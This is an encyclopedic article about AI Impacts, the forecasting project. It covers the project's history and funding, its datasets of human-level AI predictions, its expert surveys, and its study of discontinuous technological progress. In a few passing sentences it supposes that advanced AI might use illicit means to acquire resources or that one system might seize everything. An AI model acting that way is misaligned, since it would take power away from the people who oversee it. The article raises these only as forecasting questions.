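# AI Impacts: Evidence Pages, Technology Trends and Expert Surveys in AI Forecasting since 2014

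## What AI Impacts is and how it began

AI Impacts is a small research project that publishes evidence about when artificial intelligence will be able to do most of what people do, how abruptly it will get there, and what will follow. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded it in 2014, according to EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)*. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later left, but Grace, whose background is in philosophy, economics and human ecology, has stayed. News coverage has mostly been about the project's surveys of AI researchers, but much of its work consists of reference pages, some on subjects outside computing, such as cotton gins and syphilis.

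The founders thought that people were discussing an important subject badly. AI Impacts' About page calls public discussion of these issues "highly fragmented and of limited credibility". In *AI Impacts project*, which introduced the site to readers of the online forum LessWrong, Grace wrote that the idea was to take evidence and arguments already "kicking around" in disconnected places and apply them to the big questions. The discussion also had little research behind it. The project's grant summary, which Kumar (2016) reprinted in *AI Researcher Katja Grace*, states that very little work had addressed when the transition to advanced AI would happen or how to make it go well.

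AI Impacts planned to lay out the considerations behind current views, find where people disagreed and why, and collect whatever data bore on the disagreement. Its stated audiences are researchers whose work relates to AI, philanthropists who fund such research, and policy-makers whose decisions depend on what they expect from AI. Its questions include when advanced AI will arrive, how much warning there will be, how it will affect the economy, what goals such systems might pursue, and whether anything people do now can affect the long-term outcome.

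### Human-level AI and the two premises

Most of these questions refer to "human-level AI", which is an imprecise term. AI Impacts (2014) define it as AI that can reproduce approximately everything a human can do, but most of the project's pages use it loosely, for AI that can do roughly everything people can do intellectually. It is unclear how much "approximately" allows. If some diners will always prefer a human waiter, machines will never take over waiting tables completely, yet it would be silly to withhold the label for that reason. AI Impacts raise, but do not settle, the question of whether machines that replaced every hairdresser by giving slightly worse but far cheaper haircuts would have reproduced what hairdressers do.

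Cost makes a bigger difference. A machine that does a person's work for ten billion dollars a year is human-level in one sense, but useless to an employer. Grace (2015) pointed out in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that engineers could plausibly build the expensive machine years before an affordable one, and that people often imagine the two arriving together because they haven't distinguished between them. Effects on jobs and economic growth depend on the affordable machine, but the expensive one is enough to raise concerns about how people will react to it or whether it might use illicit means to acquire resources.

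Grace also conceded that people who find the term "human-level" misleading have a point, since it suggests an even match. Skills develop at different rates, so by the time a machine acquires the last human skill, it will be far beyond human level at many others, as computers have long been at arithmetic, and will probably look strongly superhuman.

In the opening post of *The AI Impacts Blog*, on 9 January 2015, Grace (2015) based the case for the project on two premises. One is that the details of how human-level AI arrives matter. She wrote that seven years to prepare is very different from seventy, and that a week-long transition is very different from one that takes a decade. The kind of AI also matters, because software copies of human brains would call for different preparations than minds designed from scratch.

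The first of those contrasts concerns timelines, estimates of when AI will reach a given level. The second concerns takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. People disagree about how fast and how smooth that passage will be. Timelines and takeoff can vary independently, since AI could reach human level late and then improve quickly, or reach it soon and then improve gradually for decades.

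In *Why work at AI Impacts?*, Grace (2022) later described how plans would change with the time until the relevant AI arrives and the speed of takeoff. If the AI is five years away, it makes sense to plan for particular companies and officials in a world much like the present one, and to talk to them. Twenty years leaves time for slow basic research and for building relationships with institutions, since individual people may have moved on. If it is a hundred years away, she favored improving society's general ability to respond to technological risks. A takeoff of weeks leaves room only for contingency plans prepared in advance. Over decades, people could make AI safe much as they make other things safe, by building systems, watching them fail and correcting them, and through regulation.

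Grace herself has been less sure of this premise. In an interview with Filan (2021), in *10*, the tenth episode of the podcast AXRP, she said that even a real gain in certainty about timelines might not guide people's actions much, since it amounts to about one bit of information about what to do. She made an exception for the question of whether AI is a serious risk at all, because a firm "no" would free everyone working on it to do something else. She wanted more detail about how events would go, such as whether one system would seize everything or many AI-run corporations would compete each other into oblivion. On that view, such detail is more useful than a better date, though people often ask the project for dates.

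The other premise is that available data and reasoning can substantially improve guesses about these details. In the opening post, Grace gave three examples: researchers can track progress in the subfields of AI, estimate how much computing hardware the human brain represents, and measure how additional labor affects progress in software. Researchers can do all of this without knowing how to build human-level AI.

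Much of the project's evidence consists of base rates, which measure how often something has happened in comparable past cases and serve as starting estimates for new ones. Suppose, for illustration, that five technologies out of fifty had at some point leapt decades ahead of their earlier trend. Someone who knew nothing else about AI would start from a one-in-ten chance that AI will do the same, then look for reasons to raise or lower that figure. Grace described much the same procedure to Filan. When someone claims that AI will see a huge jump, she would check whether things in general see huge jumps, and then whether AI differs from them in a way that makes jumps more likely.

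The base rate is useful only if the other technologies are comparable to AI. Anyone who thinks AI is unlike cotton gins will not care how cotton gins improved, and historical data alone can't settle whether they are right. But given the base rate, a person who expects a jump in AI progress has to explain what makes AI different. Grace told Filan that she studied other technologies partly because there are many more of them than there are AIs, and partly because she is not a machine learning expert and so was less equipped for projects that require close knowledge of the field. She said the project clearly lacked expertise in AI.

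A broader objection is that the future of AI is too uncertain to study, and that everyone with an opinion has already shared it. Grace compared the problem to climate change, which many scientists have studied for decades instead of giving up after twenty hobbyists had thought about it briefly. She guessed that ten to a hundred times as much labor goes into acting on AI risk as into understanding the situation. She had not measured this carefully and was writing to attract job applicants, so the ratio deserves little weight, but the comparison with climate science holds up without it.

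### Why not on LessWrong

Much of the earlier discussion had taken place on LessWrong, a forum about human rationality founded in 2009. By 2014 activity there was falling. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* dates the peak to 2011–13 and the low point to 2016–17. Many core members stopped posting around 2013, partly because the San Francisco Bay Area community had begun to meet in person and partly because they were busy with other projects. Prominent writers left for their own blogs, and Asterisk's *Rat Traps* lists Grace among the top LessWrong writers who started one. *LessWrong 2.0*, a post about the forum's decline, describes it as "no longer a focal point" for this sort of material.

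That partly explains the timing, but the form of the work probably mattered more. Grace and Christiano wanted pages they could keep revising as evidence came in, whereas a forum post is dated and draws comments for only a few days. Grace later distinguished "a vibrant corner of the blogosphere" from a serious research effort, and put the existing discussion of AI's future in the first category. She nonetheless announced the project on LessWrong and was still posting its news there in 2022.

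Universities were not an obvious place for this work either. Grace told Filan that academics tend to know a good method and look for questions that suit it, while AI Impacts starts from a question and uses whatever method it can find, "which is often a bad method". She said she was probably being unfair to academics. But her description fits much of what the project has published, which gives rough answers to questions that few others were trying to answer.

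### From the first site to the wiki

The first AI Impacts website appeared in 2014. *MIRI's September newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2014) reported its launch to supporters of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Grace already worked part-time for MIRI as a researcher, and Christiano often collaborated with it. MIRI then received a donation specifically to improve the site. MIRI's *An improved "AI Impacts" website* (2015) describes how its staff and the two founders moved the content to a sturdier platform that was easier to navigate and made some improvements to the content.

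The rebuilt site opened in January 2015 with a blog alongside the research pages. Grace described it as "something like a (brief) encyclopedia" of semi-original forecasting research, and the blog was there to show readers the most interesting findings before they got lost among the pages. She and Christiano put the content in the public domain, so that anyone could reuse it. (One LessWrong reader took the copyright waiver at the bottom of the home page for a warning, and found it unfriendly.)

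This arrangement lasted about eight years. Stewart and Grace (2022) announced in *December 2022 updates and fundraising* that a wiki would replace the pages, which had always worked more or less like one. By the end of March 2023, all the research pages were on the wiki and the blog had moved to the newsletter service Substack, according to a quarterly newsletter from AI Impacts (2023). The old site is still up, but a page found there may not be the latest version.

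### Money and people

AI Impacts had very little funding in its first years. In May 2015, Grace (2015) asked readers for donations, calling better forecasts "a neglected leg of AI preparations". Two months later, *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) announced grants of $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford, and $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risks. The second grant was part of a contest that distributed about $7 million from Elon Musk and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The two grants could pay one part-time researcher until September 2016.

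Larger sums followed. According to EA Forum, by July 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given AI Impacts more than $450,000, Open Philanthropy more than $180,000 and Effective Altruism Funds $75,000. The Open Philanthropy figure matches its first three grants but omits a fourth, of $364,893, which Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support* dates to June 2022. With that grant included, the three funders had given about $1.07 million.

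| Date | Funder | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Future of Humanity Institute | $8,700 | work until September 2015 |
| July 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $49,310 | the year after that |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $32,000 | general support |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $100,000 | general support |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $50,000 | general support, through MIRI |
| 2020 | Effective Altruism Funds | $75,000 | Long-Term Future Fund |
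| to July 2022 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | over $450,000 | several rounds |
| June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $364,893 | general support |
| late 2022 | Jaan Tallinn | $546,000 | through the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $620,000 | general support over two years |
| after June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $345,000 | expert survey; amount updated March 2024 |
| 2026 | Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz | $112,000 and $239,000 | general support, through MIRI |

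Open Philanthropy's six grants total $1,511,893, almost nine-tenths of it awarded in June 2022 or later. Stewart and Grace wrote that they had expected a grant from the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, to cover the 2022 survey, but never received it because FTX collapsed. An earlier version of the EA Forum entry listed $250,000 from the Future Fund, but editors later removed that line.

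The staff grew in bursts as funding increased. Wiblin and Harris (2018) mentioned in *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn’t a great guide* that AI Impacts was advertising for part-time and full-time researchers in August 2018. It had as many as seven people one summer, Grace recalled, but only two full-time in March 2022. That year's hiring round drew more than 250 applicants and brought the full-time staff to seven, including one researcher still being hired. Six interns also worked there over the summer. Rick Korzekwa became director, and Grace became lead researcher and kept a veto over his decisions.

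A team of that size was expensive by the project's standards. In December 2022 Stewart and Grace had about $662,000 and expected it to last five to eight months, a spending rate of roughly $83,000 to $132,000 a month. At that rate, Open Philanthropy's two-year grant from 2023 would have lasted less than eight months on its own.

The team has since shrunk. AI Impacts now lists Grace as its only researcher, with two people in support roles, and gives MIRI as its base. It lists eighteen past contributors, including Christiano, Korzekwa and all four researchers from the 2022 hiring round. Some former staff have gone on to other forecasting work. Publication has also slowed. After a post in December 2024, the AI Impacts blog published nothing until 31 October 2025, when Grace answered questions about the survey's methods. That was still the newest post in May 2026. The AI Impacts donations page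 still has an appeal for help with costs in 2023, but the project does have more recent funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists the two 2026 grants in the table, which total $351,000, as general support for AI Impacts, with MIRI as the receiving organization.

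## How a question became a page of evidence

AI Impacts' research pages began as an outline. Grace and Christiano had been writing what they called structured cases in Workflowy, a program for making nested bulleted lists. A claim such as "AI is risky" went at the top, with the claims that supported it indented below, and the support for each of those indented further. Anyone who accepted the lower claims should have accepted the one above, so a reader who rejected the conclusion could work down the list to find exactly where they disagreed. Grace told Filan that the result was "very annoying to look at". The website kept this structure but gave each claim its own page, with prose underneath instead of more bullets.

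### Choosing a question and dividing it

The questions that matter most to people's decisions are usually too hard to answer directly, so the staff break them into smaller questions until they reach some that data can answer. In an example Grace gave in 2022, they start by asking whether AI progress will jump suddenly, then how often progress in other technologies has jumped, and then about particular cases, such as whether penicillin abruptly changed the trend in syphilis.

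By then the staff had written down about a hundred possible projects. Grace told Filan how they chose among them in one round. Everyone scored the projects in a spreadsheet, considering how useful an answer would be and how well equipped they were to find it, and then they argued about the projects that excited one person but not the others. They made the final choice intuitively, also taking into account promises to funders. Grace judged a project's importance by how much its answer might change considered views on the big questions. She also preferred projects that add a fact, because readers can fit a new fact, such as one about cotton gins, into their existing views but have little reason to adopt somebody else's overall judgment.

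AI Impacts planned to spend about a day on each question, publish a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and return to the question only if someone needed a better number. Grace admitted that this mostly didn't happen, with "investigations often expanding to be large clusters of pages before any go up".

### The parts of a page

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* is a short example of how a page works. It examines whether people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to have their predictions published. The page opens with a three-sentence summary of its findings. Predictions that human-level AI will arrive soon are probably more likely to be made public, and public statements are probably more optimistic than surveys as a result. The difference in median dates appears to be less than a decade.

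Under the heading "Support" come five reasons to expect the bias:

- People tend to state beliefs that they think others don't hold. ("Homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work".) This favors very late predictions as well as very early ones.
- Someone who expects AI in ten years has more cause for concern, and so for writing about it, than someone who expects it in a hundred.
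- A collector may record "AI will arrive by 2029" as a prediction and overlook "AI will not arrive by 2029". An early version of the dataset described below counted the futurist Ray Kurzweil's side of a bet on that date but left out that of his opponent, Mitch Kapor.
- Some late predictions never get made. The author of a book about the year 2050 who expects AI in 2070 has no occasion to mention it.
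- Optimists about AI are more likely to become AI experts, and people listen to experts. This reason has a page of its own.

The next part explains how to measure the bias. Most of these effects should be weaker in surveys, since answering one takes little effort and is usually anonymous, and people mostly decide whether to take part before they see the questions. The gap between surveys and public statements therefore gives a rough estimate of the bias. A list of implications then links the result to the pages that use it. The page ends with an invitation to send suggestions and a warning that the staff "will not address all of them".

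AI Impacts intended such pages to be "continuously revised" as disagreements came up. This one dates from 29 May 2015, and AI Impacts last updated it in September 2017.

The page's claims are easier to separate than they would be in an essay covering the same ground. A reader can reject the argument about concern and keep the other four, or cite the ten-year figure without taking a position on whether AI is dangerous. If the figure turns out to be wrong, the list of implications shows what else has to change.

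These pages take a lot of work, though. Grace wrote that even the most basic analysis tended to get "bogged down in details of details", and the wiki's AI Impacts sitemap includes a page of incomplete case studies. The pages can also be dull, especially for someone who lands on one about syphilis without knowing what larger question it helps answer. Grace acknowledged to Filan that many of the top-level pages that would make sense of the lower ones don't exist. She thought the low-level findings were hard to use for anyone who wasn't working on the big questions.

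A less obvious drawback is that neutral prose can hide how much somebody had to decide. The project's 2015 review of past AI predictions has several examples.

### Ninety-five predictions become sixty-five

MIRI had commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to collect public predictions of human-level AI, which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala then categorized and analyzed. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* presents an edited version with 65 predictions, down from 95. The staff removed duplicates, survey results entered as one person's view, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, entries that were not about general AI, and data that looked too biased to correct. They also added some missing predictions. They "may have removed some entries for other similar reasons", a description too vague to help much in repeating the work. The deleted rows are still in the spreadsheet,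 most with an explanation.

They then had to turn sentences into dates. Armstrong and Sotala had reduced each statement to a single median year. AI Impacts recorded up to two years for each:

- The *minimum probable year* (minPY) is the earliest year by which the statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist.
- The *maximum improbable year* (maxIY) is the latest year by which the statement implies that AI is less likely than not to exist.

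"AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both minPY and maxIY. "I disagree that we will have human-level AI in 2050" gives a maxIY of 2050 and no minPY. Someone who says AI will obviously exist before 3000 gets a minPY of 3000, even if they privately expect it in twenty years. The minPY dates are therefore an upper bound, and people's real even-odds dates are earlier.

The median minPY was 2037 and the median maxIY was 2033. Both means were 2067 because of a few extreme predictions. On Armstrong and Sotala's reading, the median was 2030 both before and after AI Impacts edited the data, which shrank the dataset by nearly a third. The median therefore depended more on how the predictions were read than on the edits.

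How far away people predicted AI would be hardly depended on when they made the prediction (the correlation was 0.13). This is less surprising given that most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another. The exceptions were the six predictions made before 1980, which all put AI less than the median of 30 years away. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of all six doing so is one in 64, or 1.6%. This calculation assumes that nobody chose 1980 as the cutoff after looking at the data.

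AI Impacts also checked the Maes-Garreau law, the supposed tendency to predict that AI will arrive just within one's own lifetime. If people did this, older forecasters would predict fewer years until AI. The correlation between age and predicted time was −0.017, which is close to zero.

### Who expects AI soonest

The staff sorted the forecasters into four groups. AGI here means artificial general intelligence, and AGI researchers are those trying to build it directly, as opposed to AI for particular tasks. These are the groups' median minPY dates:

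| Predictions made | AGI researchers | Other AI researchers | Futurists | Others | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | none | 1988 | 2031 | 2036 | 2024 |
| 2000 onwards | 2033 | 2051 | 2030 | 2101 | 2042 |

The later row covers 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, 6 futurists and 6 others, so the results for the last two groups deserve little weight. The 18-year gap between the two kinds of AI researcher is better supported. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) reports that about 85% of the AGI researchers gave dates earlier than the median AI researcher's. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* puts the gap at about five years between the most optimistic members of each group and at least about sixty between the least optimistic. "Expert" forecasts usually mix the two groups, and Grace estimated that the mix alone could shift the median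 by around two decades.

On the dataset page, the staff say only that they did the sorting "as best we could, according to their apparent research areas and activities". Four days later, Grace wrote in a blog post that the procedure was "quick and imprecise" and relied mostly on Christiano's knowledge of the people, plus some Googling. Christiano didn't think he had looked at the dates before sorting, but he probably knew some of them already. Grace also wondered whether his idea of a futurist depended on how confidently a person talked about futuristic technology. If it did, the futurists' optimism comes partly from the sorting.

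Grace considered several explanations for the AGI researchers' early dates. They may be overoptimistic about their own projects, as people generally are. They may know more than others because they are closer to the work. Or optimists may be more likely to enter the field, which would make AGI researchers more optimistic than other AI researchers even if everyone were reasonable and equally informed. Superior knowledge would be a reason to listen to them, while the other explanations would be reasons to discount their dates. She tried to distinguish the explanations by the shapes of the curves, but they all fit the data about equally well.

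AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* opens with much stronger claims. Its summary states that AI experts "probably systematically underestimate time to human-level AI" and that the scale of the bias "appears to be decades". Further down, the staff concede that superior knowledge is hard to rule out, and that the bias is probably at most as large as the gaps between the groups. The summary therefore presents an upper bound as an estimate, which is a problem because the format makes it easy to read only the summary.

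### Surveys before 2016, and the test for publication bias

AI Impacts had also gathered earlier surveys. With the MIRI collection, these made up all the public predictions of AI that the staff knew of, wrote Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) covers twelve of them, leaving aside the project's own. Seven asked for the years by which participants saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, with these medians:

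| Year | Participants | Number | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | AGI-09 conference | 21 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| 2011 | Future of Humanity Institute's winter conference | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| 2011–12 | AI and AGI researchers, interviewed by Alexander Kruel | 37 | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| 2012 | AGI-12 conference | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| 2012 | Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
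| 2013 | Leading AI researchers | 29 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| 2013 | Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |

The even-odds dates all fall between 2035 and 2050. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because AGI enthusiasts were heavily represented and the milestones differed between surveys. The AGI-09 milestone was passing the Turing test. Kruel asked about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. In the 2012 and 2013 surveys, the milestone was machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person.

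Three more surveys asked for a date without any probability. The median answer was 2085 in one, more than fifty years away in another, and somewhere between 2030 and 2050 in the third. The economist Robin Hanson instead asked roughly ten experts how far their own subfields had come toward human ability in the past twenty years. About half answered between 5% and 10% of the way. At 10% every twenty years, the whole distance would take two centuries.

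The oldest survey is Donald Michie's from 1972. Fewer than a third of his 67 participants expected human-level AI by 1992, and the median estimate was fifty years away, further off than in surveys forty years later. AI Impacts pointed out that this conflicts with the common belief that early AI researchers were wildly optimistic. It also contrasts with the six public predictions from before 1980, which all put human-level AI less than thirty years away. Publication bias would produce that pattern, although one survey and six statements are little evidence.

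For a more systematic test, AI Impacts compared survey medians with the medians of public statements by similar kinds of people. The median from the AI researchers Kruel interviewed was 11 years later than the median from AI researchers' public statements, while the median from his AGI researchers was 2 years earlier than that of their counterparts. The AGI-09 median was 7 years later. Bainbridge's 2005 survey of technology experts, most of them outside AI, had a median of 2085, which was 23 years later. Three other surveys fell within the expected range. The staff described the overall difference as "on the order of a decade" on this page, but as less than a decade on the page about publication bias.

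The comparison is weaker than either phrase suggests. Kruel's interviews are in both sets of data, so AI Impacts partly compared them with themselves. Public statements can also give dates later than the speaker's real even-odds year, which would hide part of the bias. The largest difference, 23 years, may be an error. The staff got it by comparing Bainbridge's 2085 with a median of 2062 for "others", but the same page gives a median of 2101 for others since 2000 and doesn't explain the discrepancy. Pooling early and late predictions might account for it, but the dates for the other groups all come from predictions made since 2000. If 2101 is used instead, Bainbridge's participants were 16 years earlier than comparable public statements, and the average of the four differences drops from about ten years to zero.

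The reasons for expecting publication bias still seem good, but this test barely measures its size. The page includes all the numbers, so any reader can see this limitation.

### Project lists and bounties

AI Impacts also published questions it had not yet investigated. Its *Possible Empirical Investigations* suggests estimating how AI spending is divided between hardware and researchers, and testing old and new versions of chess programs to distinguish gains due to better software from those due to faster machines. Another entry proposes checking how much neuroscience has contributed to AI. The staff's impression was that it had contributed very little, but they acknowledged that this could be hindsight.

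A workshop in January 2015 produced another list of projects, on "multipolar" futures, in which many AI systems or their owners share power. AI Impacts tagged the projects that were concrete enough to start on. *Promising research projects* (AI Impacts, 2018) marks those well suited to people outside the organization, beginning with a review of what makes forecasts accurate. In December 2020, AI Impacts (2020) added a list of the top-level questions that all this work should help answer, such as how much risk advanced AI will pose and what kinds of algorithms it will use.

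In August 2015 the project experimented with paying for help, and Grace (2015) announced two bounties. AI Impacts (2015) offered $50 to $500 for a historical example of abrupt technological progress. Entrants had to email a paragraph of the form "A caused abrupt progress in metric B", with sources that would probably include at least one series of measurements over time. The staff wanted large jumps within a year that affected a broad category of technology. They already had two good examples, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and guessed that they would pay about $500 for another as good as nuclear weapons.

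The smaller bounty paid $20 to $100 for an example of someone acting against a risk at least fifteen years away. A submission needed only one sentence and a citation. The staff would pay more if the risk was new and if the action would have been much less useful without that risk. Saving for retirement did poorly on both counts, because poverty in retirement is a familiar risk and savings are useful anyway. The physicist Leo Szilard's secret nuclear patent of 1934 was a reasonably good example, but the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA was not, because the scientists there were worried about immediate dangers.

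In *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, Hsu told *Discover* magazine readers how to enter. Both offers closed on 3 November 2016. According to the terms page, there was a large backlog of entries to check, so the bounties shifted some of the work from finding examples to verifying them. Nobody was paid for a technology that improved smoothly, so the entries could show that jumps happen and what they look like, but not how often they happen.

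### Pages that nobody updates

AI Impacts revised some pages for years. It published its overview of abrupt technological progress in February 2015 and was still updating it in March 2021 (AI Impacts, 2015). But revision is easy to neglect. Stewart and Grace noted that the output of a project whose pages change over time is harder to measure than that of a normal research institution, and their own list of the year's achievements was mostly new pages and posts.

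The move to the wiki left many pages in two places. On the old site, the survey review is marked as out of date and links to the newer version. The predictions dataset has no such notice, although AI Impacts (2015) has a copy on the wiki that was last updated in December 2020. Some numbers also differ between pages. The median for futurists since 2000 is 2030 on the dataset page and 2031 on AI Impacts' page about group differences.

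AI Impacts has expanded the wiki's version of the survey review from twelve surveys to twenty, but the discussion below the table mostly stops at 2016. According to the summary, every median from surveys after 2016 for a 10% chance of human-level AI is in the 2030s, except for one in 2046. The table, however, lists 2029 and 2027 for the project's own surveys of 2022 and 2023. The page is marked "under active work", but Harlan Stewart made the last change on 9 January 2024 and has since left. An AI Impacts overview of timelines, last updated in May 2023, still puts the latest expert medians in the 2050s, although the 2023 survey's median was 2047.

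Only employees and a few colleagues can edit the wiki, according to the AI Impacts guide for editors, so no wider group of volunteers could take over when the staff shrank. As of late April 2026, the latest edit in the change feed was a fix to a citation's formatting on 30 May 2024.

Other organizations now do some of the same work. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews expert forecasts much as the survey page did and weighs the selection effects in each. The panel behind Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives its views every month, so its forecasts don't depend on someone updating an old page.

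## Measuring sudden jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts investigated how often a technology leaps far ahead of its own past trend. Various people worked on this between 2015 and 2019, and by April 2020 they had histories of 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives. The results are in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), whose main authors are Grace, Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo.

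AI Impacts calls such a jump a discontinuity and measures it by how many years earlier the advance arrived than expected from the previous trend. Using years allows comparison between different kinds of progress, such as increases in building height and in the temperature at which superconductors work. AI Impacts counted only discontinuities of at least ten years, classifying those under 100 years as moderate and the rest as large.

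### From a suggestion to a number of years

The work began with about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, many came from questions on Facebook and Quora, from personal contacts and from the project's bounty. The staff also searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs and noted their subjects. In December 2019, they had still not started or not finished investigating about fifty suggestions.

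Suggestions often name an invention, but a jump has to occur in some measure, and an invention usually affects several. A new cotton gin, which removes the seeds from cotton, might change how much cotton a worker gins in a day, what it costs to produce a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, how many workers get hurt, and the value of cotton. The staff chose measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data. They left out measures that were bound to jump for uninteresting reasons, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street around the time her household discovered a cheap supplier. They also left out measures that were nearly the same as ones they already knew had jumped.

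Some data came from existing datasets. For the rest, the staff searched online until they thought they had most of what was readily available. They concentrated on the years just before an apparent jump, where a missing record could make a gradual rise look sudden. For each date, they recorded the highest value they were confident had been reached. If a record from 1909 was between 10 and 12, they entered 10, and if they knew only that an improvement happened between 2010 and 2015, they dated it to 2015.

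The next step, estimating the earlier rate of progress, involves the most judgment. At each data point, a researcher decided what the trend had been up to then, choosing a straight line or an exponential curve by default. Researchers favored an exponential in ambiguous cases and generally didn't look for curves that fit better. They then took the average rate between the first and last points of the chosen stretch. They kept using the old rate after a single jump and started a new, faster trend only after two in a row. The second of two quick jumps therefore looks large partly because the researchers compared it with the old rate, which the first jump had already made doubtful.

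The size of the jump then follows from a formula:

> discontinuity in years = (new value − previous value) ÷ past progress per year − years elapsed

Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, progress had been two units a year, and a new development reaches 800 units. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms, because the percentage growth rate stays constant. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) gives the example of HMS *Warrior*, which measured 6,039 tons in 1860, 47% more than the Royal Navy's record from the year before. The record had been growing by about half a percent a year. At that rate, a 47% increase would take 78 years, and subtracting the one year that had passed leaves a discontinuity of 77 years.

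The formula subtracts elapsed time, so if nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero. A drawback of dividing by the past rate is that a modest step can count as thousands of years of progress if earlier progress was close to zero. For more than four thousand years, nobody built anything over 20% taller than the tallest Egyptian pyramid. The Eiffel Tower was therefore about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in record heights, a bigger jump by this measure than the atomic bomb.

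The last step is meant to catch cases like this. A researcher judged whether each jump was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend, and called it robust if so. The Eiffel Tower's 10,000-year jump was not called robust. Neither were the jumps for two cotton gins from 1747 and 1788, which appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, because the staff may not know about earlier machines. The judgments are subjective, but AI Impacts published them in a spreadsheet, so readers can replace any they disagree with.

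### The ten largest clear jumps

The 38 trends contained 88 discontinuities of ten years or more. Of these, 39 were large, 20 were robust, and 14 were both. One event can cause jumps in several related measures, so the 88 discontinuities came from only 63 events. Grace finds the number of events more interesting than the number of discontinuities, because anyone can define arbitrarily many similar trends. Ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust:

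| Year | Event | Measure | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | first transatlantic telegraph | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | second transatlantic telegraph | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German artillery piece | altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
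| 1919 | first non-stop transatlantic flight | speed of carrying passengers or weapons across the Atlantic | 351 for weapons |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | longest bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | first nuclear weapons | explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | first intercontinental ballistic missile | speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | the ceramic YBa2Cu3O7 | highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

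Grace described the circumstances of each jump in *Discontinuous progress in history*, an April 2020 AI Impacts blog post. Several of the technologies were less useful than one might expect from the size of the jump. The 1858 telegraph cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. A ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words, so the cable counts as a jump of two thousand years only because the staff chose to measure a 140-character message. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years and was eventually used to lay cable, including the second telegraph on the list. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 42 kilometers into the air, but the shell was small and the gun was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city.

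The transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Airplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could set an Atlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The airplane that finally crossed, in 1919, did so at around four times the speed of the fastest liners. Grace estimated that if the Wright brothers' first airplane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Ballistic missiles had to pass a similar threshold. A missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so to cross the ocean it has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots, far above the speed of any airplane at the time. Someone following the progress of rockets could have predicted that jump.

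### How common are they?

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large robust discontinuity. The staff treat 32% as a loose upper bound for technological trends in general, because they looked into these cases after someone thought they might have been abrupt. The bound is loose partly because they studied some trends only over short periods and could have missed jumps at other times.

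The twelve trends also overlap, covering only seven subjects. Three measure the height of structures, and in all three the jump is the Pyramid of Djoser. Two measure ship size, and three measure the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The other four concern altitude, bridges, explosives and superconductors.

AI Impacts also found that the same selected trends had, on average, one large robust discontinuity per thousand years, and that 1.4% of new data points produced one. These jumps made up 14% of the total progress in an average trend. The rate per thousand years averages each trend's own rate, so a trend with a few decades of data counts as much as one with several thousand years.

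Grace concluded that large jumps are more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". She had earlier assumed there were few because good examples were hard to find, but the staff then came across many without particularly looking for them. She also noticed that jumps tend to come with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress at some point, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and around the time of the 1987 jump the rate rose to 5.7 degrees a year. Grace described the link between jumps and changes of pace as a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it.

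### Nuclear weapons and the inventions that did not jump

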